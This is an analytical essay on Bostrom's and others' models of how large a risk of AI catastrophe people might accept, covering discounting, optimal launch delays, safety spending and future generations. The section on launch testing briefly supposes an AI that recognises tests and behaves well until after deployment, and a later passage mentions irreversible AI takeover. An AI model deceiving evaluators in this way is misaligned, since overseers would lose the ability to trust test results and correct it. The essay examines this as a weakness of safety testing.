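But "twice as good" is a strong claim, because it implies accepting a large risk of death. Someone who believed a launch would make every year of life twice as good without lengthening it, and who valued years accordingly, would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death to get it. If every year would be ten times as good, they would accept up to 90 percent. A person in constant pain or extreme poverty might well agree to this, but it's hard to imagine many healthy and fairly contented people doing so. In Jones's model at γ = 2, even infinite consumption makes a year of an average American's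 life only 1.17 times as good.

### Discounting the later centuries

The 97 percent also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom drops this assumption in his later models and uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year as his middle case. The mortality hazard is 1/40, or 0.025, without superintelligence and 1/1,400, or about 0.0007, after a successful launch. Adding 0.03 to each gives 0.055 and 0.0307, so

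p* = 1 − 0.0307/0.055 = 44 percent

At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18.2 discounted years and one of 1,400 years is worth 32.6, so a life 35 times as long is less than twice as valuable. About 95 percent of the value of the longer life falls in its first century. Even immortality would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, which gives a p* of 45 percent. Whether people could live for 1,400 years or 14,000 therefore makes little difference to p*.

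For his discounted models, Bostrom publishes optimal launch dates instead of break-even probabilities, but his results agree with this calculation. If safety never improves and the discount rate is 3 percent, he finds that people should launch at once when the risk is 20 percent and never when it is 50 percent. The switch happens at 44 percent.

If life after the launch is twice as good, p* at a 3 percent discount rate rises from 44 to 72 percent. Quality matters again because discounting removes most of the benefit of a longer life. The table applies Bostrom's hazards to his low, medium and high discount rates. Its last column adds his middle value for curvature, which makes each extra year worth less than the one before.

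| Discount rate | 1,400 years, same quality | Twice as good | Twice as good, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 55% |

Bostrom uses a 3 percent discount rate, doubled quality and γ = 0.26 for much of the paper. These values give a p* of 61 percent, which is a fairer summary of his now-or-never assumptions than the 97 percent. The 61 percent is still more than twice the 25 percent at the top of Dario Amodei's range.

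A 3 percent rate of pure impatience means that a 30-year-old would care only half as much about being alive at 53 as about being alive now. Some people behave this way, for example when they smoke or put off saving for retirement, but many regret it later. A person who thinks this kind of impatience is a mistake should use a lower rate, and p* will then be closer to 97 percent unless extra years lose value for some other reason.

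### How much more is a longer life worth?

One such reason is that people may care less about additional years when they already expect many, as Bostrom's coin flip suggests. He suspects that many people with 40 years left would refuse an even chance of immediate death or 81 more years, although the average outcome, 40.5 years, is slightly longer.

His γ of 0.26 is the middle case in a range from 0.15 to 0.35, which he derives from health economists' estimates. A person with this γ would turn down the coin flip for 80 years but accept it for more than 102 years.

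This much curvature lowers the undiscounted 97 percent only slightly. With γ at 0.26, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35^(1 − 0.26), or about 14, times as much as one of 40 years, compared with 35 times as much with no curvature. Because 14 is still a large multiple, p* falls only to 93 percent. At the top of Bostrom's range, where γ is 0.35, p* is 90 percent.

This is because going from 40 years to 1,400 takes slightly more than five doublings, and a person whose values follow this curve would accept the same risk for each one. Suppose someone would accept at most a 20 percent chance of death to double their remaining years. They would take that risk to go from 40 years to 80, again from 80 to 160, and so on. The chance of surviving five such gambles is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. Adding the last step, from 1,280 years to 1,400, brings their p* for the whole extension to 68 percent. The p* is 42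 percent for someone who would risk at most 10 percent to double their years, and 23 percent for someone who would risk at most 5 percent.

So refusing the coin flip is compatible with almost any p* for superintelligence. It shows only that a person would not accept a 50 percent risk of death to double their remaining years, and it would be more useful to know the largest risk they would accept. Bostrom's γ of 0.26 implies that they would accept up to 40 percent. That seems high for a healthy 40-year-old with a family, who would be accepting a 40 percent chance of dying today to live to 120 instead of 80.

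Another problem with applying the curve to 1,400 years is that the curve never levels off. For some people the value of a longer life might have a ceiling, as the value of consumption does in Jones's model when γ is above 1. Suppose someone values 1,400 years only 1.25 times as much as 40, so that the extra 1,360 years are worth a quarter as much as the 40 they already expect. Then p* is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20 percent.

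It would be hard to identify people for whom the value of a longer life has a ceiling by asking about ordinary lifespans. Suppose someone values x years in proportion to 1 − e^(−κx), with κ = 0.04. They would risk up to 17 percent to double their 40 years, and someone whose values follow Bostrom's uncapped curve could give the same answer. But the first person values 1,400 years only 1.25 times as much as 40, so their p* for 1,400 years would be 20 percent, compared with 61 percent for the second person.

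Bostrom checks his results with a function of this shape and finds that it gives broadly similar launch dates. But he sets κ at about 0.004, a tenth of the value in this example, so the function approaches its ceiling much more slowly. Without discounting, that κ would give a p* of 85 percent. He notes that the uncapped curve usually fits the health-economics data better. Those data offer little evidence about most of the 1,400 years, though, because they lie far beyond any lifespan people have experienced.

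### Is life full at seventy?

Some people hold a stronger version of this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup". They think it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it, because a human life is like a cup that can only hold so much. This differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which people who would otherwise miss a normal lifespan have a special claim to treatment. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but a full cup would still be about 70.

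Suppose a 30-year-old has Bostrom's 40 expected years, with 35 of them before age 70 and five after, since some people die young and others live past 90. If years after 70 are worth nothing, N is 35, and the only benefit of a successful launch is protection from dying before 70. The launch would almost certainly bring the person to 70, so S is about 40 and p* is about 1 − 35/40, or 12.5 percent.

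The break-even probability, p*, is much higher if years after 70 have even a little value. If each is worth a tenth of an earlier year, N is 35.5 and S is 40 + 136, or 176, so p* is 80 percent. If each is worth a hundredth, p* is 35 percent. There are 1,360 later years, so even at a tenth of the value they add up to more than an ordinary lifetime. This approach gives a low p* only if a person believes that late years are worth almost nothing even when they are healthy.

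The full-cup view also changes who stands to lose from a launch. The young could lose the years before 70 that they would probably have had, while people over 70 have little to lose and, unless the quality of life improves, little to gain. Bostrom accepts that on this view people should want a much later launch.

He rejects the view itself. Old age today often brings several illnesses at once, loneliness and the loss of friends, and he thinks people mistakenly blame age for the effects of these. He argues that a person of 75 restored to youthful health, with friends and family who could also expect to live for centuries, would have as much to look forward to as a child. This is persuasive about the 76th year and perhaps the 150th. It is much harder to judge whether the 900th year would be as welcome, and even a healthy person with friends might run out of things they want to do.

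Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who decided on their behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later would give up even less time. This is good evidence that the very old and sick want to keep living, contrary to the full-cup view.

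Bostrom doesn't mention that it is also evidence against large quality weights. Someone who would give up no more than one month in 12 for excellent health values their present life at 11/12 or more of a healthy one. Perfect health would then improve the life of even a hospitalized 80-year-old by at most about 9 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, p* is 49 percent with a 9 percent improvement and 72 percent with a doubling. To double the quality of life, superintelligence would have to make life much better in ways other than health.

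### Killing 97 percent of people

The probability in Bostrom's model is the chance that AI kills everyone, not the chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it ends up with goals people don't share. Bostrom points out that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97 percent, and plausibly 100 percent, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If 10 percent of people survived and lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 140 years even if misalignment were certain. This assumes that the survivors would get the same medicine and have lives worth living under an AI they had not wanted.

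In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the share of people who die. A reader of the paper thought this footnote undermined the whole argument. Suppose someone offered to extend the lives of about 3 percent of humanity, or 234 million people, to 1,400 years by killing everyone else today. The survivors would have 328 billion years of life in total, the same as 8.2 billion people, roughly the current population, with 40 years each. Under the simple model, this massacre, which almost everyone would call monstrous, is therefore no worse than leaving everyone alone, and is an improvement if slightly more people survive.

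Jones noted that his models also treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. The equivalence holds in any calculation that averages each person's prospects and ignores how the deaths are related. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the massacre, which leaves some survivors, to a 97 percent chance of extinction, so anyone who finds the massacre unacceptable should also reject the gamble.

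Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent. He said it was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the distribution of benefits and the diminishing value of extra years, so the paper also develops more complicated models. Bostrom says that even those do not support any particular policy by themselves.

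This is the right way to read a break-even probability, and it fairly answers anyone who quotes the 97 percent as a recommendation. But the paper invites that misreading in places. Its abstract says that high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", without repeating that this refers only to the interests of existing people. The working paper also calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the version posted online for discussion calls it "plausible".

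The reader also pointed out that lower figures don't remove the objection. With Bostrom's middle assumptions, p* is 61 percent, and the corresponding massacre would kill about 5 billion people to extend the lives of the other 3.2 billion. The objection is to treating one person's extra centuries as compensation for another person's death, and changing the discounting or curvature can't fix that.

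Bostrom had two further replies. One is that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance but produces extremely unequal results, with most people dead and a few living for centuries. Many people care about equal results as well as equal chances, and in the extinction gamble everyone shares the same fate. This difference counts in favor of the gamble. Someone who dislikes inequality but doesn't care about future generations could consistently reject the lottery and accept the gamble.

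His other reply is that actively killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. This distinction supports a government's decision not to ban AI more than a company's decision to launch a system it believes has a 61 percent chance of killing everyone. The company would cause the deaths by its own action, although it would not intend them. A surgeon who operates at such a risk is in a similar position, and the patient's consent is usually what makes the operation permissible.

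## When waiting or paying for safety is possible

The 97 percent figure applies to people who must launch superintelligence now or never have it. If they can launch later at a lower risk, launching now is justified only if it is better than launching at the best later date. With the same lifespans and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, p* for launching at once drops to about 19 percent.

### What a year of waiting gains and costs

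Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk p that a launch causes catastrophe at a constant proportional rate r. The annual mortality hazard is again m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it.

Suppose people are considering one more year of waiting. It's easiest to count the gains and losses as fractions of the 1,400-year life. Research lowers the risk by r × p, so everyone has that much more chance of surviving the launch. Everyone also lives through an ordinary year in the meantime, which is worth m₁ of the longer life. But a fraction m₀ of people die before the launch, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of the longer life. Waiting is better if

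rp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p)

so launching at once is best only if p is below

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom reaches the same result with calculus. If the risk today is p₀, a launch after t years gives each person an expected

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years of life. The first term is the life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best date, and the risk remaining on that date is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The same number therefore does two jobs. People who start below it should launch at once, and people who start above it should wait until the risk has fallen to it. Bostrom credits an earlier model with a similar structure, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), which weighs safety progress against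 the yearly risk of human extinction instead of individual deaths.

If the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 3 percentage points of risk. It also deprives 2.5 percent of people of their 70 percent chance of surviving the launch, a loss of 1.75 points, so waiting is better. If the risk is 10 percent, waiting a year removes only 1 point of risk and the loss is 2.25 points, so launching is better.

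### How long to wait

The table gives p* for launching immediately at several rates of safety progress, then the best delay for three starting risks. The delays come from Bostrom's results, and all but one match the values recomputed from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | p* for launching at once | Best delay from 20% risk | From 50% risk | From 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
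| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The exception is the delay of 31.4 years. The version of the paper posted online for discussion gives 14.3 years, which looks like a copying error because the neighboring cell, for a starting risk of 80 percent, has the same value. A reader who reimplemented the model also got 31.4. Launching after 14.3 years instead of 31.4 would reduce the expected years of life from 218 to 186.

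The difference between now-or-never and now-or-later is clearest at a starting risk of 50 percent with 10 percent progress a year. Never launching gives 40 years of life and launching at once gives 700, so launching is much better if the choice is now or never. But waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. Waiting 20 years, about twice as long as necessary, gives about 813, which is still well above the 700 from launching at once.

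The 19 percent figure applies if people can choose the best launch date. If their only options were to launch now or in exactly ten years, p* would rise to 29 percent, because ten years is longer than a moderate risk requires.

Bostrom points out that both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by around 8 percent a year. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, a year of waiting removes half a point of risk, which is too little to make up for the people who die in that year. If it falls by 99 percent a year, people should wait until it is down to about half a percent, which takes only a year. The delays are short in both cases, but the risk at launch is 50 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other, so readers can infer very little about the danger of a launch from a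 recommendation to launch soon.

### The constant hazard

A hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives the right life expectancy, 40 years, but greatly overstates how many people will die soon. In a population of 8.2 billion, it implies 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population. The model assumes the same risk every year, but most people now alive have a low chance of dying this year and a much higher one several decades from now.

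This hardly affects the now-or-never comparison, where only the total number of years counts. It matters a great deal for timing, because the cost of a short delay depends on how many people die during that delay. Replacing m₀ with 0.0076 in the rule, and keeping safety progress at 10 percent a year, gives

p* = (0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.0076 + 0.105) = 6 percent

instead of 19. Bostrom does not make this substitution, and neither do the readers who replied to him online, so the 6 percent is a new calculation and not a published result.

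A constant death rate of 0.76 percent a year implies a life expectancy of 132 years, but the calculation doesn't require people to live that long, because the gain and loss from a short delay depend only on the death rate at the time. If the death rate instead starts at 0.76 percent and grows by about 3.7 percent a year, life expectancy is 40 years. People facing a 20 percent risk should then wait about 8 years, compared with 8 months under the constant rate, and people facing a 50 percent risk should wait about 15 years, compared with 9.4.

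The correction is smaller if people discount the future and expect a better life after the launch, since waiting then has a cost even for those who survive it. With a discount rate of ρ and life q times as good after the launch, Bostrom's rule becomes

p* = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

The table applies both death rates to his simplest case and to the case with a 3 percent discount rate and doubled quality of life.

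| Yearly fall in risk | Simplest case, 2.5% die each year | Simplest case, 0.76% | Discounted and twice as good, 2.5% | Discounted and twice as good, 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% | 61% | 47% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% | 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

With doubled quality, p* at 10 percent progress falls from 25 to 16 percent, a moderate drop. The case for an early launch is stronger if it relies on life becoming much better afterwards than if it relies on the number of people dying now.

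Death rates also vary widely with age, which an average obscures. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries already have the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a launch. For them m₀ equals m₁, so in the simplest case p* for launching at once is zero, and any safety progress is a reason to wait until they are older.

One reader asked whether people who repeated the calculation every year would ever launch, or would keep finding another delay worthwhile. In Bostrom's model they would eventually launch, because the delay ends at a fixed level of risk and the risk keeps falling. But repeating the calculation can lengthen the wait, because births keep a population young and its death rate doesn't rise as a fixed group's would. If the rate stayed at 0.76 percent, people starting from a 20 percent risk would wait about 11 years in total, three years longer than the original group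 would have chosen.

### One percentage point a year

People who give little weight to future generations often use the rule of thumb that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. In Bostrom's model, waiting is better if the yearly fall in risk, rp, is more than m₀(1 − p) − m₁. At a risk of 10 percent, this threshold is 0.6 points with the current death rate and 2.2 points with Bostrom's constant hazard. Barnett gets about 0.8 points by using nearly the same death rate as in the 0.6-point calculation but assuming that everyone who dies during the delay would have survived the launch.

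One point a year is therefore a reasonable approximation, if slightly too favorable to an early launch. How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is down to 10 percent, and if it halves each year, until it is down to 2 percent. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting is never worthwhile, however high the risk is.

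The rule concerns the timing of one launch, and a successful launch would end the trade-off. The rule looks more reckless if there are many launches of increasingly powerful systems, each with its own risk and its own reason to hurry, because the risks accumulate. A society that accepted a 1 percent risk of extinction every year would have a 63 percent chance of destroying itself within a century. People who accept the rule can still favor a long delay. Someone who puts the current risk at 30 percent and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should want to wait about ten years.

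### A pause after the system exists

A constant rate of safety progress is a strong assumption too. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Once they have the system, they can examine it, run it under restrictions, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress that slows once researchers have solved the easier problems.

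Bostrom's multiphase model lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before the system exists, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. Once the system is available, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year from then on. Bostrom also includes a 3 percent discount rate, doubled quality of life and a γ of 0.26.

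For a system that is ready today, under the slower schedule, the best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent. These delays fall near the ends of stages because p* depends on r. When progress slows from 25 to 5 percent a year, another year of waiting removes much less risk, so a launch that was premature just before the slowdown becomes worthwhile.

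In this model, a launch after a short pause can still be dangerous. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by 48 percent, so someone who started at 50 percent launches at 26 percent. They stop waiting then because Bostrom assumes that the risk is about to start falling more slowly. He has no measurements of how fast the risk from such a system would fall. If the 25 percent pace continued instead, a person with the same discount rate and expected quality of life, but no curvature, would wait about four years and launch at a risk of 12 percent.

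In Bostrom's model, people can also shorten the time before the system exists. Suppose it would normally take ten years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year. From a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to skip those ten years and then pause for 1.3 years, which moves the launch 8.7 years earlier. Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works because research is slow before the system exists and fast afterward, so people gain by reaching that point sooner.

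The advice depends on people being able to pause at the end. In the same example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and no curvature, rushing and then pausing for 1.3 years is worth 46 discounted years of today's quality. Rushing without a pause is worth 33, slightly less than the 34 from taking the normal ten years without a pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and a developer with a three-month lead that pauses for 1.3 years will be overtaken unless its rivals also stop.

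The model also assumes that going faster doesn't make the system more dangerous, except by reducing the time for research. That seems optimistic, because a hurried project might choose a design that is harder to control, or neglect the tools that would let researchers make rapid progress later. If hurrying raised the starting risk in the example from 50 to 70 percent, the risk after the 1.3-year pause would be 37 percent instead of 26.

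Lower ordinary mortality lengthens the best pause mainly for people who care about the distant future and still face a large risk, so it matters less than the earlier correction might suggest. Bostrom considers a case where other medical advances cut the death rate to its post-launch level as soon as the system is ready. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause stays at 1.3 years, but with a starting risk of 80 percent it grows from 6.3 years to 18. At a 1.5 percent discount rate, the best pauses in this case are about 5 and 34 years.

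### Launching when the tests are good enough

So far the decision-maker has known the risk. In Bostrom's testing model, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk when the system becomes available. It could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, which averages to 50 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the actual risk by another fifth, and the probability of failing the test equals the current risk.

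A test run at the very start would lower the average risk from 50 to about 20 percent if the system passed, and raise it to about 80 percent if the system failed. The results shift the average this much because the safest systems nearly always pass and the most dangerous nearly always fail. But a system with a 20 percent risk passes almost as often as one with a 10 percent risk, so the tests are poor at telling moderate risks apart.

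When people can test the system, they keep working until the evidence is good enough to launch, instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backward from the latest possible date. At each step, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more progress and perhaps another test result. If the system is ready today and later progress is 5 percent a year, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose risk was really 1 percent, and 8.9 years for one whose risk was really 99 percent.

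The average benefit of tests is small. In that scenario, they delay the launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent, which raises expected utility by 3.6 percent. If later progress is 10 percent a year, tests bring the launch forward by two years and slightly raise the risk. Across all eight scenarios, the gain ranges from 0.06 to 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

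The model may also make tests look too good, because it assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail them. A system that could recognize a test and behave well until after the launch might pass every time, and its passes would make people more confident without making them safer. Tests are also useful only if the people in charge would let the results affect their decision to launch, a condition that Bostrom calls crucial.

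### Pausing in the growth models

In Jones's models, by contrast, people mainly lose economic growth while they wait. Houlden added a pause to the version in which society can switch AI on and off. In that version, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 30 percent a year, and each year of use brings a 1 percent risk of extinction.

Houlden first tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent in the most favorable case and lowered it by up to about 0.4 percent in others. It helped only when the value of extra consumption fell slowly as consumption rose, and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. People who highly value extra consumption run AI for longer, so they benefit more from making each year of use safer.

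Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause, with each year of pause cutting the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. The original results included pauses of 5 years, which cut the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and 13 years, which cut it to 0.27 percent. When the value of extra consumption fell quickly as people got richer, the best choice was not to pause at all. This was odd, because someone who gains little from faster growth should be willing to wait for it.

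In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had searched for a local optimum, a choice better than any slightly different one, and had missed better choices further away. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the original code gave none. In a rough calculation with γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, pausing for 20 years and then using AI makes the future about 1 percent more valuable than using it at once, which agrees with the correction. Citing the original post as evidence that cautious planners should not pause would mean relying on the faulty results.

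### How much to spend on safety

People can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety research without delaying the launch. Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much a society should spend to make it safer. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He also calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, provided that the spending is effective.

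Jones's model adds that condition. A single extinction risk arrives after a period of ten years, and until then people divide their income between consumption and safety. The risk after spending x per person is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people, and α is how effective the spending is. In the main case δ₀ is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and each year's worth of GDP eliminates half of whatever removable risk remains. People care only about their own lives, and γ for consumption is 2.

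The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. The result follows from valuing a life at 180 years of consumption, though the price may seem huge for a third of a percentage point. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The simulations assumed that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk.

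| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Simulations with at least 1% | Simulations with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 65% | 33% |
| Modest concern for future generations | 18.4% | 84% | 15% |
| Selfish, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 87% | 13% |

The average includes the third of selfish simulations in which spending nothing is best, because the risk is small or money can't do much about it. Jones lists evidence on the effectiveness of safety spending as an open question, so the simulations show only how much people should be willing to pay if it works. I also doubt that safety research could usefully absorb 8 percent of GDP in its first years, because the field would first have to train far more researchers.

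This model further limits what a break-even probability can justify. In the main case, Jones's approximation implies that spending nothing on safety is best only if the initial risk is below about 0.3 percent. In his earlier working paper, launching beats never launching at risks of up to 4.9 percent when AI brings 10 percent growth and γ is 2. The models differ in other ways, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest a wide range of risks at which launching is better than never launching and still much worse than paying to make AI safer first. A 1 percent risk falls within that range. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

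*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion from different scenarios. Growiec and Prettner compare a best case, in which the AI that takes over shares human goals, with cases where its goals differ. In some of the cases where goals differ, humanity dies immediately after the takeover, as in Jones's model. In others, humanity dies later, either through a chance event or because the AI acts after gaining new information or a new ability.

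Their result that a planner might refuse to develop the technology holds only if utility is bounded. With unbounded utility, the planner would accept the gamble but still pay heavily to improve the odds. The case for safety spending is therefore stronger than the case for refusing to launch, because it doesn't depend on utility being bounded. Growiec and Prettner consider their estimates conservative because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse.

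Their delayed catastrophes also reveal a gap in the timing models, in which the danger from AI ends once people survive the launch. If a launch instead left a 1 percent chance of extinction every year afterwards, life expectancy after a successful launch in Bostrom's simplest model would drop from 1,400 years to 93. With the original 2.5 percent death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, p* for launching at once would fall from 19 to 11 percent. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. If so, people who discovered this continuing danger after the launch could no longer switch the system off.

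## Whether future generations count

If AI kills everyone, it also prevents future generations from being born. Bostrom's figures of 97, 61 and 19 percent don't include those generations. Counting them usually lowers the break-even probability, p*, often to 1 percent or less, but under some assumptions it raises p* above 90 percent.

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom himself made one of the best-known arguments for putting future people first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that humanity could eventually settle a large region of space and support more than 10^23 human lives there. Until then, stars burn energy that nobody uses, so each year of delay prevents an enormous number of possible lives. Someone who cares about those lives might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

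Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of its value, the same as a rise of one percentage point in the chance of extinction. Bostrom expected the future to last for billions of years, so he concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

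The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 would survive to enjoy a settled universe, Bostrom wrote, extinction would take about 40 years from each of them. He considered this loss comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. But if life extension might arrive in time for some of those people, they have a reason to want progress to be fast as well as safe. His 2026 paper examines this possibility in detail. It leaves out the impersonal view, and Bostrom says he may never write that part.

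A now-or-never comparison on the impersonal view can give an extremely small p*. Suppose a successful launch gives each living person 1,360 extra years but doesn't benefit the 10^23 people who could live later, and suppose those people will live with or without a launch, unless a launch goes wrong. There are about 12 trillion of these future people for each person alive today. Even if each of their lives is worth only 40 years, p* is about 3 in a trillion.

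### A rule for humanity's survival

That calculation assumes humanity would be safe without superintelligence. Daniel Binder's 2021 model instead includes a probability h, for each year before a launch, that something else destroys humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. A successful launch ends this danger because superintelligence can defend people against it. The only aim is to make humanity's long-run survival as likely as possible.

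If the risk of a launch is p₀ today and falls at a rate r, the chance that humanity survives with a launch after t years is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first part is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer by r × p. It also brings a chance h of losing everything, including the 1 − p chance that the launch would have worked. Waiting is better as long as rp is greater than h(1 − p), so launching at once is best only if p is below

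p* = h / (h + r)

The rule that counts future generations is nearly the same as the rule for people now alive, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of destruction in place of each person's yearly risk of death. Humanity's risk is probably much smaller, which is why the break-even probability, p*, is usually lower.

In Binder's example, the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the risk of a launch by 10 percent a year, so p* is about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, humanity should wait about 29 years, which raises its chance of survival from 80 to 96 percent. In the simplest model that counts only existing people, the best delay from the same starting risk was 8 months, or about 8 years with realistic death rates.

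The table compares the two rules. The figures for existing people use the current death rate and Bostrom's simplest case, which assumes no discounting and no improvement in quality of life.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Existing people | Humanity's survival, background risk 1% a year | Humanity's survival, background risk 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 0.9% |
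| 50% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Caring about the long-run future can justify taking more risk. Someone who counts future generations and thinks humanity has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each year should accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence than someone who counts only existing people.

The background risk accounts for almost all of p* in this model. If each year of delay lost a billionth of the future and did no other harm, and safety improved by 10 percent a year, launching would be justified only once the risk had fallen to about 1 in 100 million. p* also depends on how much superintelligence would reduce the background risk. If it only halved a background risk of 0.1 percent, and every year of humanity's survival counted equally, p* would be about 0.5 percent. If it left the background risk unchanged, p* would be zero.

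Binder points out that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity is certain to die out eventually without superintelligence. Any launch with some chance of success is then better than never launching, so the break-even probability p* is 100 percent if the choice is now or never. Under the same assumptions, p* is 1 percent if humanity can choose the launch date. But a permanent background risk is a strong assumption, since treaties, vaccines or settlements beyond Earth might also reduce it.

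Binder was surprised by how easily the model could justify risks of a few percent. He worried more about governments and other groups that care mainly about their own survival, because they face more danger than humanity as a whole. In his example, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of 9 percent, about nine times the level that is best for humanity. He suggested that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire by bringing the risk low enough for such a government to launch. In the model, however, that government would have launched a few years later anyway, once the risk fell to 9 percent. The technique does harm only if people would have used those years for something else, such as negotiating an agreement to wait.

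The model treats every future in which humanity survives as equally good. It leaves out the chance that people survive a launch but live badly under an AI they can't control, or under whoever controls the AI. Including such outcomes would lower p*, possibly by a great deal if they were worse than extinction.

### When counting the future raises p*

In the growth models of Jones, giving more weight to future people can lower or raise p*, depending on whether AI also makes people live longer. A lower discount rate makes later generations count for more. Jones cuts the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. These are his results for a launch that brings infinite consumption, at γ = 2:

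| Effect of AI on mortality | Original discounting | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Halves it | 30.4% | 91.2% |

A year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c when consumption is c times today's level, and infinite consumption raises this to 7. In the first row, less discounting raises the total gain from infinite consumption from 25 to 39, and the value of the whole future after a successful launch from 350 to 1,273. The gain grows more slowly because people in the distant future would be rich even without AI. Dividing 39 by 1,273 gives a p* of 3.1 percent, and p* approaches zero with still less discounting.

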